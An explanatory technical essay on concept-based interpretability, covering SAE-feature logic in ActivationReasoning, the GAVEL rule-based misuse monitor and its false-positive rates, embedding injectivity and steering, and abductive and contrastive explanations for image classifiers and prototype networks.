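Concept predicates for language models often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Researchers call the entries in the list features. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) explains that sparsity encourages each feature to capture one fairly specific meaning, so a feature might detect a concept without anyone labelling examples. One SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about 262,000 features, 64 times the number of coordinates in the embedding.

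In the simplest SAEs, a feature's value is ReLU(w · h + b) for an embedding h, so the feature is active on a half-space, like a linear probe. Many SAEs also keep only the k largest values at each token and set the others to zero. A feature can then become inactive because others are stronger, much as hasCon(wheels) could become false when a developer added a concept to the vocabulary.

A feature can also be inactive when its concept is present. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which is active on only seven of ten such words because more specific features activate on the other three instead. A rule that begins "if the word starts with S" would be vacuously true on those three.

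Conjunctions make the problem worse. In tests with known underlying features, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some SAE features active for single concepts switched off when those concepts occurred together, though the effect was moderate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that joining sparse features with "and" can exclude true examples of a concept, because each feature may cover a different part of the concept.

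### From activations to propositions

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025) builds a logic on these features. A concept c consists of a name, a scoring function r_c and a threshold τ_c. The scoring function takes the SAE's output at token t and returns a score a(c, t). The score can be the value of one feature, a weighted average of several, or the output of a shallow decision tree that tests features in turn.

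The method finds the features for "bridge" by comparing each feature's average value on tokens labelled "bridge" with its average on all other tokens, and picking the features with the largest difference. It then sets the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "bridge" tokens accepted and the share of other tokens rejected.

When the model reads new text, the scores become propositions in one of two ways:

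- c is true at token t when a(c, t) > τ_c.
- c is true of the sequence when the average of a(c, t) over all its tokens is greater than τ_c.

The user supplies rules such as

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA ⇒ Golden Gate Bridge.

In forward chaining, a solver adds the conclusion of every rule whose condition is true and repeats this until nothing new follows. In one test problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The solver applies these rules in turn and derives that Alex is not fast.

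Implications therefore have a different role here than in Con_spec, where an implication is a claim about the network that a counterexample can refute. In ActivationReasoning, no embedding can refute the Golden Gate Bridge rule, because the solver makes the conclusion true whenever the condition is true.

### Truth at a token and truth of a text

In a sentence about a selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, USA, the three concepts in the rule's condition are strongest at different words. The conjunction can then be true of the sentence although no single token satisfies it. With two concepts, two tokens and a threshold of 1, the scores might be:

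| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both above 1 | no | no | yes |

This cannot happen with a single concept, because if its average score is above the threshold, its score on at least one token must be too. Under Helff and colleagues' formula, with the same threshold for tokens and sequences, sarcasm can therefore be true of a sequence only if it is also true at some token, although they suggest that such abstract concepts can emerge only at the sequence level.

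Averages also depend on text length. If eight tokens with scores of 0 follow the two in the table, both averages fall to 0.4 and the conjunction becomes false, although the text still mentions both concepts. The alternative is to count a concept as present if it is true at any token. This makes false detections more likely in longer texts, because each token is another chance for one. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* supports relying on the highest scores, since it finds that they carry the reliable concept signals. It also suggests that SAE training may spread the evidence over more tokens, which would make averaging less harmful for SAE features.

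A text can contain the concepts "threat" and "taxation" without any single token having both. A developer therefore has to decide whether the rule "threat and taxation" requires both concepts at the same token or only somewhere in the text. Rules with "or" don't require this choice, because both readings give the same result.

Either way, the order of the concepts is lost. In a second test by Helff and colleagues, a system reads the colours of a train's cars and names the country whose flag has those colours in that order. The printed rules for Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria all require green, white and red to be present, so plain conjunction cannot distinguish the three countries. With the Gemma-2-9B model, the system still got all three right every time when the text named the colours directly, so the implementation presumably uses their order in some way that the rules do not show. Temporal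 operators such as "then" could state the order, as in the logic for robots in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

### What the solver contributes

The Alex problem comes from PrOntoQA, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about invented categories. After the solver derives an answer, ActivationReasoning adds a vector for "true" or "false" to the model's embeddings so that the model will give that answer. The percentages of correct answers, by number of reasoning steps, were:

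| System | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B with ActivationReasoning | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned for instructions, with written reasoning and a vote over four samples | 92.4 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 74.4 | 66.4 |
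| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.0 | 76.0 | 64.4 |

ActivationReasoning stays above 93% while the stronger baselines get worse with each added step. But the researchers give the problem's statements to the solver as ready-made rules, and a solver with correct rules makes no more mistakes over five steps than over one. The baselines get the same statements as text. One variant received the identical structured rules in its prompt and still scored about 50%, so the baselines' disadvantage is the lack of a solver. The result shows that the system can recognise the concepts in a question and pass the answer back to the model, not that the language model reasons better. The baselines also date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

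The researchers passed the answer back by steering the model with hand-chosen vectors for "true" and "false", and accuracy depended heavily on the steering strength. With Gemma, accuracy on one-step questions was 94% at a strength of 0.4, 78% at 0.5, and 34% at 0.6. Guessing would give 50%, so at 0.6 the model probably often gave neither answer. Printing the solver's conclusion directly would avoid this problem.

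Helff and colleagues also tested the method on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm, such as terrorism and privacy violations. The rules are simply that each kind of harm implies "unsafe". The single most active SAE feature gave an average balanced accuracy of 57.9%. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4% with one feature per concept, 79.2% with several, and 83.0% with concepts defined by decision trees. More than half of the total gain came from a better choice of feature and threshold, and the rest came from combining features. The user's rules were the same for all three versions of ActivationReasoning, so they cannot explain the differences in accuracy. For misinformation, even the decision trees reached only 62.0%, which suggests that the SAE has no features that fit this concept well.

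### Safety rules in GAVEL

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, use written rules to monitor conversations for misuse. The atoms of these rules are 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, or telling the user to click on something. For each element, they collect example sentences and ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element. They record the outputs of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. They then train a small recurrent network to recognise the elements from these outputs.

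An element counts as present if the detector has found it anywhere in a window, which is usually the whole conversation. The rule for tax scams is

threaten ∧ taxation,

and the rule for phishing is

create content ∧ (click ∨ provide ∨ personal information).

All nine rules in the study require at least two elements. In 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected, at least one token had several elements at once. In the other 46%, the conversation therefore satisfied the rule even though no single token did.

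Rozenfeld and colleagues tested each GAVEL rule on generated conversations, some containing the misuse it targets and some harmless but on related topics. Average balanced accuracy was 0.96, and the false-positive rate was 2% for election propaganda and tax scams and about zero for the other seven categories. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse instead of their elements had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 7% overall and 35% for phishing. The comparison supports splitting misuse into smaller concepts. A second set of results in the same paper is less favourable, with false-positive rates of 9% for racism and 14% for e-commerce scams. GPT-4, given a description of each category, did about as well as GAVEL on ordinary text.

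The researchers also ran GAVEL on everyday conversations from two public collections. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of those from DialogueSum and 8.8% of those from UltraChat. If one conversation in a thousand were malicious and the rest resembled UltraChat, about 88 of every 89 alarms would be false.

Some of these alarms may come from the rules rather than the detector. A newsletter that asks readers to click on a link satisfies the phishing rule. A school essay about an election satisfies the rule for election propaganda, which is "create content and electoral politics". Even a perfect detector would therefore flag both. Because the rules are readable, a developer can see the problem and correct it, for instance by requiring a further element.

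*GateWatch* (2026) learns its rule from data instead. It trains a classifier on SAE features, each reduced to on or off, converts it into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and removes gates until the circuit is small. The best ordinary probe is more accurate but has no readable rule.

### When truth carries over

Theorem 1 requires concept strengths and predictions to depend on the input only through the embedding. Rules about the concepts at one token meet this condition if the system reads those concepts from one layer in one forward pass (a single run of the text through the network). The input is the text up to that token, and the SAE, thresholds and solver use only the layer's vector at that token.

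Statements about the next token need more than the current token's vector. Unless the cut comes after the last layer, the head also uses the vectors of earlier tokens, so the embedding has to be the whole list of vectors at that layer, one for each token. Otherwise information bypasses the embedding, as it does when an analyst cuts a ResNet18 inside a block. Rules about averages also need the whole list. GAVEL reads more than a dozen layers at once, so for its rules the embedding is the collection of all those outputs. To add predictions to these rules, an analyst would have to place the cut before the earliest of those layers.

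A model runs once for each token it generates, so a rule about a response combines vectors from many runs. *AERIC* (2026), which describes another monitor, treats the vector at each step as belonging to the prompt plus the text generated so far. The theorem applies if that whole text counts as the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the vector at a position depends only on the text up to that position, so one run over the finished text would reproduce all the earlier vectors. The prompt alone is not enough as the input, because models usually pick tokens partly at random and the same prompt can lead to one response that breaks a rule and another that does not.

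Fibres also look different in language models. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final vector at the last token, and that training preserves this. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. The proof treats vectors as exact real numbers and excludes some designs, such as models with coarsely rounded values. Where the proof applies, each fibre contains a single text. Mangal and colleagues' proof equates a scope with the preimage of its image, an equation that fails for ResNet18 but would hold in that case.

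When each fibre contains only one text, however, the theorem's premise excludes almost nothing. Any property of a text is then a function of its embedding, including whether it has an even number of letters. But computing that function might require reconstructing the text first, which would save no work. In practice, it matters whether a simple function of the embedding, such as an SAE feature with a threshold, can compute the concept.

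Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a typical steering vector to a model's embeddings almost surely produces embeddings that match no prompt. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so their embeddings are isolated points, and a shifted point has almost no chance of landing on another one. In tests on three small models, a search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary embeddings but failed at the first token on every steered one. It is still unknown whether steered embeddings come close to those of some other prompt.

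The proof covers vectors that are random or equal to the difference between two averages. ActivationReasoning scales its vectors by the length of each embedding, so the proof doesn't cover it directly, but the same counting argument suggests that its steered embeddings also match no text. As with embeddings that no image produces, a rule can fail at these points even if it holds for every prompt to the unsteered model. The same applies to other edits, such as conceptor filters.

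A developer can restore the theorem by treating the steering as part of the encoder, provided the text so far determines how the system steers. Every altered embedding is then the encoder's output for some text, so a proof about those embeddings applies to the steered model.

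## From true formulas to what a decision depends on

Mangal and colleagues call strength predicates like wheels > ears "formal explanations" because they use the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears to check that a model predicts truck for the "right" reasons. But the rule can be true even when the prediction doesn't depend on those concepts, and an explanation requires that dependence.

### When the head ignores both concepts

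In a modified version of the toy network, the encoder keeps all three input numbers. Wheels and ears are still the first two coordinates, and the third, c, measures how much asphalt is in view. The new head gives truck the score c and cat the score 0, so the network predicts truck whenever c is positive.

In the region where a is between 2 and 3, b is between 0 and 1, and c is between −1 and 1, wheels > ears is always true, so a solver would correctly prove predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears. Yet no change to a or b can affect any prediction. The same thing can happen with photographs. If every truck in a collection has visible wheels and stands on a road, a network that responds only to roads will satisfy the rule on the whole collection.

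Reversing the implication does not help. If c runs from 0.5 to 1 instead, the network predicts truck throughout the region, so wheels > ears ⇒ predict(truck) also holds there. An implication that holds over a region, in either direction, only rules out certain combinations of concepts and classes.

A rule that held over the entire embedding space would be more informative. Suppose the head is linear, as ResNet18's is, and let u be the direction in which wheels gains most on ears. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then gives

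u = Σ λ_k (A_truck − A_k), with every λ_k at least 0,

where A_k is the head's weight vector for class k and the sum runs over the other classes. At least one of the differences A_truck − A_k must therefore point partly along u, so pushing an embedding far enough against u lets class k overtake truck. The head could not be ignoring the comparison between wheels and ears. Mangal and colleagues proved their rules only in small boxes, though, where the box itself can make a rule true.

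### Abductive and contrastive explanations

To find out what a decision depends on, we have to change something and see whether the prediction changes. There are two natural tests. We can fix some features of an input, let all the others vary, and ask whether the prediction must stay the same. Or we can vary only the features we had fixed and ask whether the prediction can change.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg, sneezes and has a headache. If the network would diagnose flu in anyone who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their age and weight, those two symptoms are sufficient. An abductive explanation is a set X of features that is sufficient in this sense and has no smaller sufficient subset. For an input v with prediction k, sufficiency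 means that

for every input x, if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in X, then the network predicts k for x.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons" as other names for the same idea. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set X of features that can change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Formally, some input x agrees with v on every feature outside X but receives a different class, and no proper subset of X allows this.

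In the original toy network, let each input number range from 0 to 3 and take the input (2, 1, 0), which the network classifies as a truck. Fixing a = 2 does not guarantee that classification, because if b = 3, cat scores 3 and truck scores 2.5. Fixing b = 1 does not guarantee it either, because if a = 0, the truck score falls to 0.5, below the cat score. Fixing both does guarantee it, so {a, b} is the only abductive explanation, and {a} and {b} are the contrastive ones. In the asphalt network, {c} is the only explanation of either kind for any truck in the region where c ranges from −1 to 1. These explanations distinguish the two networks, which the rule about wheels and ears did not.

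The two kinds of explanation determine each other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set shares at least one feature with each of them, and no longer does if any feature is removed. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, we could change the prediction while keeping the sufficient set fixed, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, changing the remaining features cannot change the prediction, so the set is sufficient. In an example from *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 hits both, and so do features 1 and 2 together, so the abductive explanations are {3} and {1, 2}.

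To compute an abductive explanation, a program can start with all features fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, a solver checks whether the features that are still fixed guarantee the prediction. If they do, the released feature stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again. Gomes and colleagues first try a quick calculation with intervals and call the solver only when that is inconclusive, which reduced the running time by up to 89%. For a photograph, however, this procedure would require 150,528 checks on the complete network, and the resulting explanation would be a list of pixel values.

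### From pixels to concepts

Canizales and colleagues keep the two definitions but replace pixels with concepts in the embedding. For a vocabulary of n concepts, let b be a list of n zeros and ones, and let erase(z, b) be the embedding z after the removal of every concept marked 0. For an image with embedding z and prediction k:

- A concept-based abductive explanation is a smallest set X such that the head predicts k on erase(z, b) for every b that keeps all of X.
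- A concept-based contrastive explanation is a smallest set X such that the head predicts another class on erase(z, b) for some b that keeps everything outside X.

In the original toy network, erasing a concept sets its coordinate to 0. For the embedding (2, 1), the four possibilities are:

| Concepts kept | Embedding | Truck score | Cat score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels and ears | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | truck |
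| wheels | (2, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | truck |
| ears | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | cat |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | truck |

The network predicts truck whenever wheels remains, and removing wheels alone changes the prediction. So {wheels} is the only explanation of either kind. The feature-based definitions also included ears because raising b to 3 would change the prediction to cat. Erasure can only remove ears, so it cannot show that strengthening ears would change the prediction.

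Centred strengths reduce this limitation, because erasing a concept with a negative strength raises that strength to zero. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one of the most common abductive explanations was a negative strength for "flight", which applied to 88% of the images.

### How to erase a concept

Ideally, erasing a concept sets its strength to zero and leaves every other concept unchanged. When all the concept vectors are perpendicular to one another, subtracting the embedding's component along the unwanted one does this. But real concepts overlap, as in the toy plane when wheels is (1, 0) and metallic is (0.6, 0.8), which points partly in the same direction. The embedding (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with each. Subtracting the wheels component gives (0, 1), which reduces wheels to 0 but also reduces metallic from 2 to 0.8.

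Canizales and colleagues propose orthogonal erasure, which looks for the vector r closest to z that has the desired dot products. Let C be the matrix with the concept vectors as its columns, and let t be the list of targets, with 0 for each erased concept and the original dot product for each of the others. The problem is to minimise ‖r − z‖² subject to Cᵀr = t. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives r = z − Cλ for some vector λ, and substituting this into the constraint gives CᵀCλ = Cᵀz − t. With G = CᵀC, the result is

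r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t),

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. In the example, Cᵀz = (2, 2) and t = (0, 2), and the formula gives r = (0, 2.5). Wheels is now 0 and metallic is still 2.

The second coordinate, which measures ears, has risen from 1 to 2.5. Ears was not in the vocabulary, so the formula did not preserve it. Adding ears to the vocabulary places three requirements on two coordinates, and they cannot all hold. The pseudoinverse then returns a compromise, (0.36, 1.48), in which some of the wheels concept remains. With a few hundred concepts in CLIP's 512 dimensions, the requirements are usually compatible, but anything outside the vocabulary can still shift.

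Orthogonal erasure changes z only within the span of the concept vectors, so with 300 concepts at least 212 dimensions of the embedding stay unchanged. A set of concepts that counts as sufficient is therefore sufficient only together with whatever those dimensions contain.

The study also uses two older methods, SPLiCE and LEACE. SPLiCE rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones, which also discards anything the sum doesn't capture. With the VGG19 classifiers, this rewriting often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so the researchers did not use SPLiCE for them. LEACE uses examples labelled for a concept to find the smallest change to the embeddings that leaves no linear classifier able to detect it. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), linear methods of this kind tend to remove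 information the task needs as well.

### Replacing many checks with one

Checking the abductive definition directly is infeasible for a realistic vocabulary. With 300 concepts and a candidate set of 10, there are 2²⁹⁰ (about 2 × 10⁸⁷) ways to keep or erase the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it predicts the original class after some erasures, restoring an erased concept never changes that prediction.

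We then only need to erase every concept outside the candidate set and run the head once. If the prediction is still k, by monotonicity it stays k as we restore the other concepts one at a time, so it is k for every combination of them.

The toy network violates the assumption because it predicts truck with both concepts erased but cat when ears are restored. The single check would therefore accept the empty set, implying that the prediction needs no concepts, although removing wheels alone changes it. The study would exclude this image because it analyses only images whose prediction changes when the whole vocabulary is erased.

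To see how often real heads violate monotonicity, Canizales and colleagues took the most widely shared abductive explanations and restored ten randomly chosen concepts, one after another. The original prediction survived in 99% of checks for lakes that a VGG19 classifier had mistaken for pasture, 88% for deer that CLIP classified correctly, 72% for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, and 53% for rivers that another ResNet18 had mistaken for farmland. They take these results as probabilistic support for the shortcut. That seems generous, because a single failing combination shows that an explanation is not sufficient and so does not meet the definition.

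Contrastive explanations are better justified. If X is a minimal contrastive set, some combination of erasures within X changes the prediction. That combination must include all of X, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. The researchers prove that checking the case where all of X is erased is therefore correct, even without monotonicity.

That proof concerns the definition, but one of their search procedures can still return sets that are too large. It starts with a set whose erasure changes the prediction and tries to drop one concept at a time. Suppose that erasing {1, 2, 3} changes the prediction, erasing any two of these concepts does not, and erasing 1 alone does. The procedure cannot drop any single concept, so it returns all three and misses {1}. Erasing the returned set still changes the head's output.

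The main search algorithm uses the hitting-set duality. It picks a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far and erases all other concepts. If the prediction stays the same, the algorithm shrinks that set to an abductive explanation. If not, the erased concepts contain a contrastive explanation, which the algorithm extracts and adds to its list. With orthogonal erasure, this took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images. With LEACE, which needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts, it often exceeded the ten-hour limit.

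### Explanations shared by many images

Canizales and colleagues tested five classifiers: CLIP with 150 concepts, two ResNet18 classifiers with 300 each, and two VGG19 classifiers, an older design, with 200. The images came from RIVAL10 and from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten categories such as rivers and annual crops. The researchers took the concepts from common caption words, filtered them for meaning and overlap, and then ranked them by average strength.

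They mainly wanted explanations that apply to a whole group of images, such as all the deer that a model classifies correctly or all the trucks that it misclassifies. In each of the four groups they report in most detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Other methods usually needed no more than ten. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones.

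These figures are less striking than they sound. The groups leave out images whose prediction stays the same when the whole vocabulary is erased, which could be up to a quarter of the images for CLIP on RIVAL10. There are also many explanations to choose from. For the lakes mistaken for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. With so many supposedly sufficient sets of concepts, it is not hard to find a few that cover the group, and no single set reveals much about why the model predicted pasture.

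Some of the explanations make sense. "Harbour" was sufficient for some ships and "forest" for some deer. For trucks that ResNet18 misclassified, erasing "van" with SPLiCE changed the prediction in 65% of images. The new prediction was not necessarily "truck", because the definition requires only that the network no longer predicts the original wrong class.

Other explanations are bizarre. For farmland that CLIP classified correctly, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most common explanations, and one explanation for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The researchers suggest that such cases reveal spurious reasoning. But the caption direction labelled "fairy" may instead overlap with whatever CLIP uses to recognise fields from above, in which case the problem is the label. The alignment map cannot be responsible, because CLIP was the classifier. It could be partly responsible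 for VGG19's explanations, which were the least plausible, because VGG19 also had the least accurate maps.

One result seems to reflect the erasure method rather than the network's reliance on the erased concepts. For farmland images that ResNet18 classified correctly, orthogonally erasing any one of "brown", "board", "box" or "tennis" changed every prediction. The network is unlikely to need all four concepts to recognise a field. More likely, almost any sizeable change to the embedding would overturn its farmland predictions. Erasing random directions, while matching the size of the change, would help to tell these explanations apart.

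### Does any image have the erased embedding?

If a contrastive explanation for the prediction "ship" consists of "sea" and "freight", it suggests that the network would no longer predict "ship" if both were absent. Canizales and colleagues tested this kind of claim by using an image generator to replace the sea and the freight in photographs with white, dirt or grass. They made similar edits to photographs of deer, cars and frogs. The models still predicted the original class for 96% of the edited images.

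The embeddings of the edited images still had positive strengths for the removed concepts. This fits the tests by Kazmierczak and colleagues and suggests that the encoders infer concepts from context. Erasing "sea" from an embedding is therefore a different intervention from removing the sea from a photograph. The explanation correctly describes what the head does with the altered vector, but it poorly predicted how the network would treat an altered scene.

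There may be no image whose embedding is the altered vector. For ResNet18 and VGG19, the researchers map the embedding into CLIP's space, erase the concept there, and use a second learned affine map to return to the classifier's space. That second map can produce negative coordinates, which ResNet18's own embeddings never have. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push internal vectors away from those that natural inputs produce. This can be harmless if the head treats the new vectors like nearby natural ones, but it can be misleading if the head responds to them in ways that no natural input would trigger.

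Erasure can be incomplete as well. One check used hand-picked images with wheels and a separate linear probe in the classifier's own space, where a score of 1 means present and 0 means absent. Erasing wheels lowered the wheels score from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing ears, which those images did not contain, lowered it to 0.84, a drop more than half as large. Part of both drops may come from mapping between the two spaces and back. When the researchers computed the return map by inverting the first map instead of learning it from images, erasing wheels raised the wheels score from 0.93 to 10.6.

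Because of these errors, the head may still be using what remains of wheels when a prediction survives their erasure, and a changed prediction may be due to damage to some other concept. *MANCE* (2026) tries to limit such damage by estimating where natural embeddings lie and keeping changes close to them. In 119 settings, including 40 attributes of faces in CLIP's embeddings, this gave a better balance between removing a concept and preserving the rest. An embedding close to natural ones may still not come from any image, but the head's response to it is more likely to be relevant.

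### A guarantee for every matching input

Some networks allow proofs of sufficiency for real inputs. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored examples called prototypes. In ProtoPNet, the original design, the encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per patch. Each prototype is a vector taken from a patch of a training image, and its activation is its highest similarity to any patch in the new image. A linear layer turns the activations into class scores.

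Such networks usually explain a prediction by showing the most active prototypes. Soria and colleagues show with an invented example why this can mislead. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes, and an image produces these activations:

| Prototype | Activation | Emperor weight | Royal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
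| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts royal. The royal beak's activation of 8, which would be the usual explanation, does not guarantee this prediction. Another image could have the same activation for the royal beak, together with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The network would then predict emperor, by 137 to 115, although the royal beak would still be the most active prototype.

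Adding the next prototype to the explanation solves the problem. Suppose the royal beak has activation 8, the neck patch has 3, and no other prototype exceeds 3. The worst case for royal is 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crests. Royal still wins by 95 to 81, so the two activations guarantee the prediction for every image in which no other prototype exceeds 3.

An abductive latent explanation is a condition of this kind on the network's internal ("latent") vectors. Whenever an input's embedding meets the condition, the network predicts the class in question. The proof covers every combination of activations within the limits, including combinations that no image produces, which can make the guarantee harder to prove but cannot make it false. A contrastive explanation, however, relies on a single altered embedding, and if no image has that embedding, the explanation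 does not apply to any image.

Soria and colleagues also use distances to narrow the limits. If a patch is at distance 2 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the triangle inequality places the patch between 3 and 7 from B. A second known distance restricts the patch further. If it is at distance 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the prototypes are 5 apart, it must lie on the intersection of two spheres, which fits inside a sphere of radius 2.4. Without calling a solver, the algorithm adds patch–prototype distances until the predicted class outscores every rival even in the worst case, then removes any distances the proof doesn't need. Because the limits are approximate, a smaller set of distances may still be sufficient.

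### The price of the guarantee

Explanations that guarantee the prediction are often much larger than the ten or so prototypes that ProtoPNet explanations traditionally show. Soria and colleagues needed more than ten prototypes on average for six of seven datasets, and 239 for CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The explanations based on distances averaged 671 patch–prototype pairs for correctly classified birds and required all 98,000 available pairs for misclassified ones. The researchers regard this as a finding about prototype networks, which people often describe as interpretable by design.

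*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. For cosine similarity, the method uses angles, because they obey the triangle inequality and cosine similarity does not. If a patch is 30° from one prototype, and that prototype is 50° from a second, the patch is between 20° and 80° from the second, so their cosine similarity lies between 0.17 and 0.94. In PIP-Net, the similarities at each patch sum to 1, so if a patch has a similarity of 0.7 to one prototype, no other prototype can have a similarity above 0.3. For prototypes with a Gaussian spread, the method converts similarities back into ordinary distances before applying the sphere argument.

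The design of the head makes a large difference to how long it takes to find the prototypes a prediction depends on. PIP-Net's head has few non-zero weights and no negative ones. Its predictions on photographs of pets needed only 30 prototypes on average, and finding them took less than a tenth of a second. On photographs of birds, the geometric methods timed out for both the cosine and the Gaussian networks. For ProtoPNet, the sphere method took about 41 minutes per bird.

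The guarantee from Soria and colleagues is stronger than the one from Canizales and colleagues. It covers every input that meets the condition, whereas a concept-based abductive explanation covers a finite number of edits to one embedding, and the single check tests only one of those edits. Concept-based explanations, however, are short, use words, and work for ordinary classifiers. Prototypes have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents. Soria and colleagues have not yet developed contrastive explanations for prototype-based networks.

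The stronger guarantee is easier to obtain for prototype networks because their heads receive only the activations. ResNet18's head receives all 512 coordinates of the embedding, and fixing the strengths of 18 concepts would leave most of the embedding free to vary. A developer could confine the embedding to a box and try to prove a Con_spec rule with the prediction on the right, such as wheels > ears ∧ metallic > ears ⇒ predict(truck). Mangal and colleagues attempted rules of this form but reported results only for rules with the prediction on the left.

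Such a rule would also need a vacuity check, which means dropping the condition and testing the rule again. If predict(truck) fails somewhere in the box but wheels > ears ⇒ predict(truck) holds throughout, the rule needs its condition. In the toy networks, where a box lets wheels and ears vary independently of asphalt, this would prove that the head uses at least one of them. In ResNet18 the concept directions overlap with others, so the head might be responding to something else that varies with wheels > ears inside the box.
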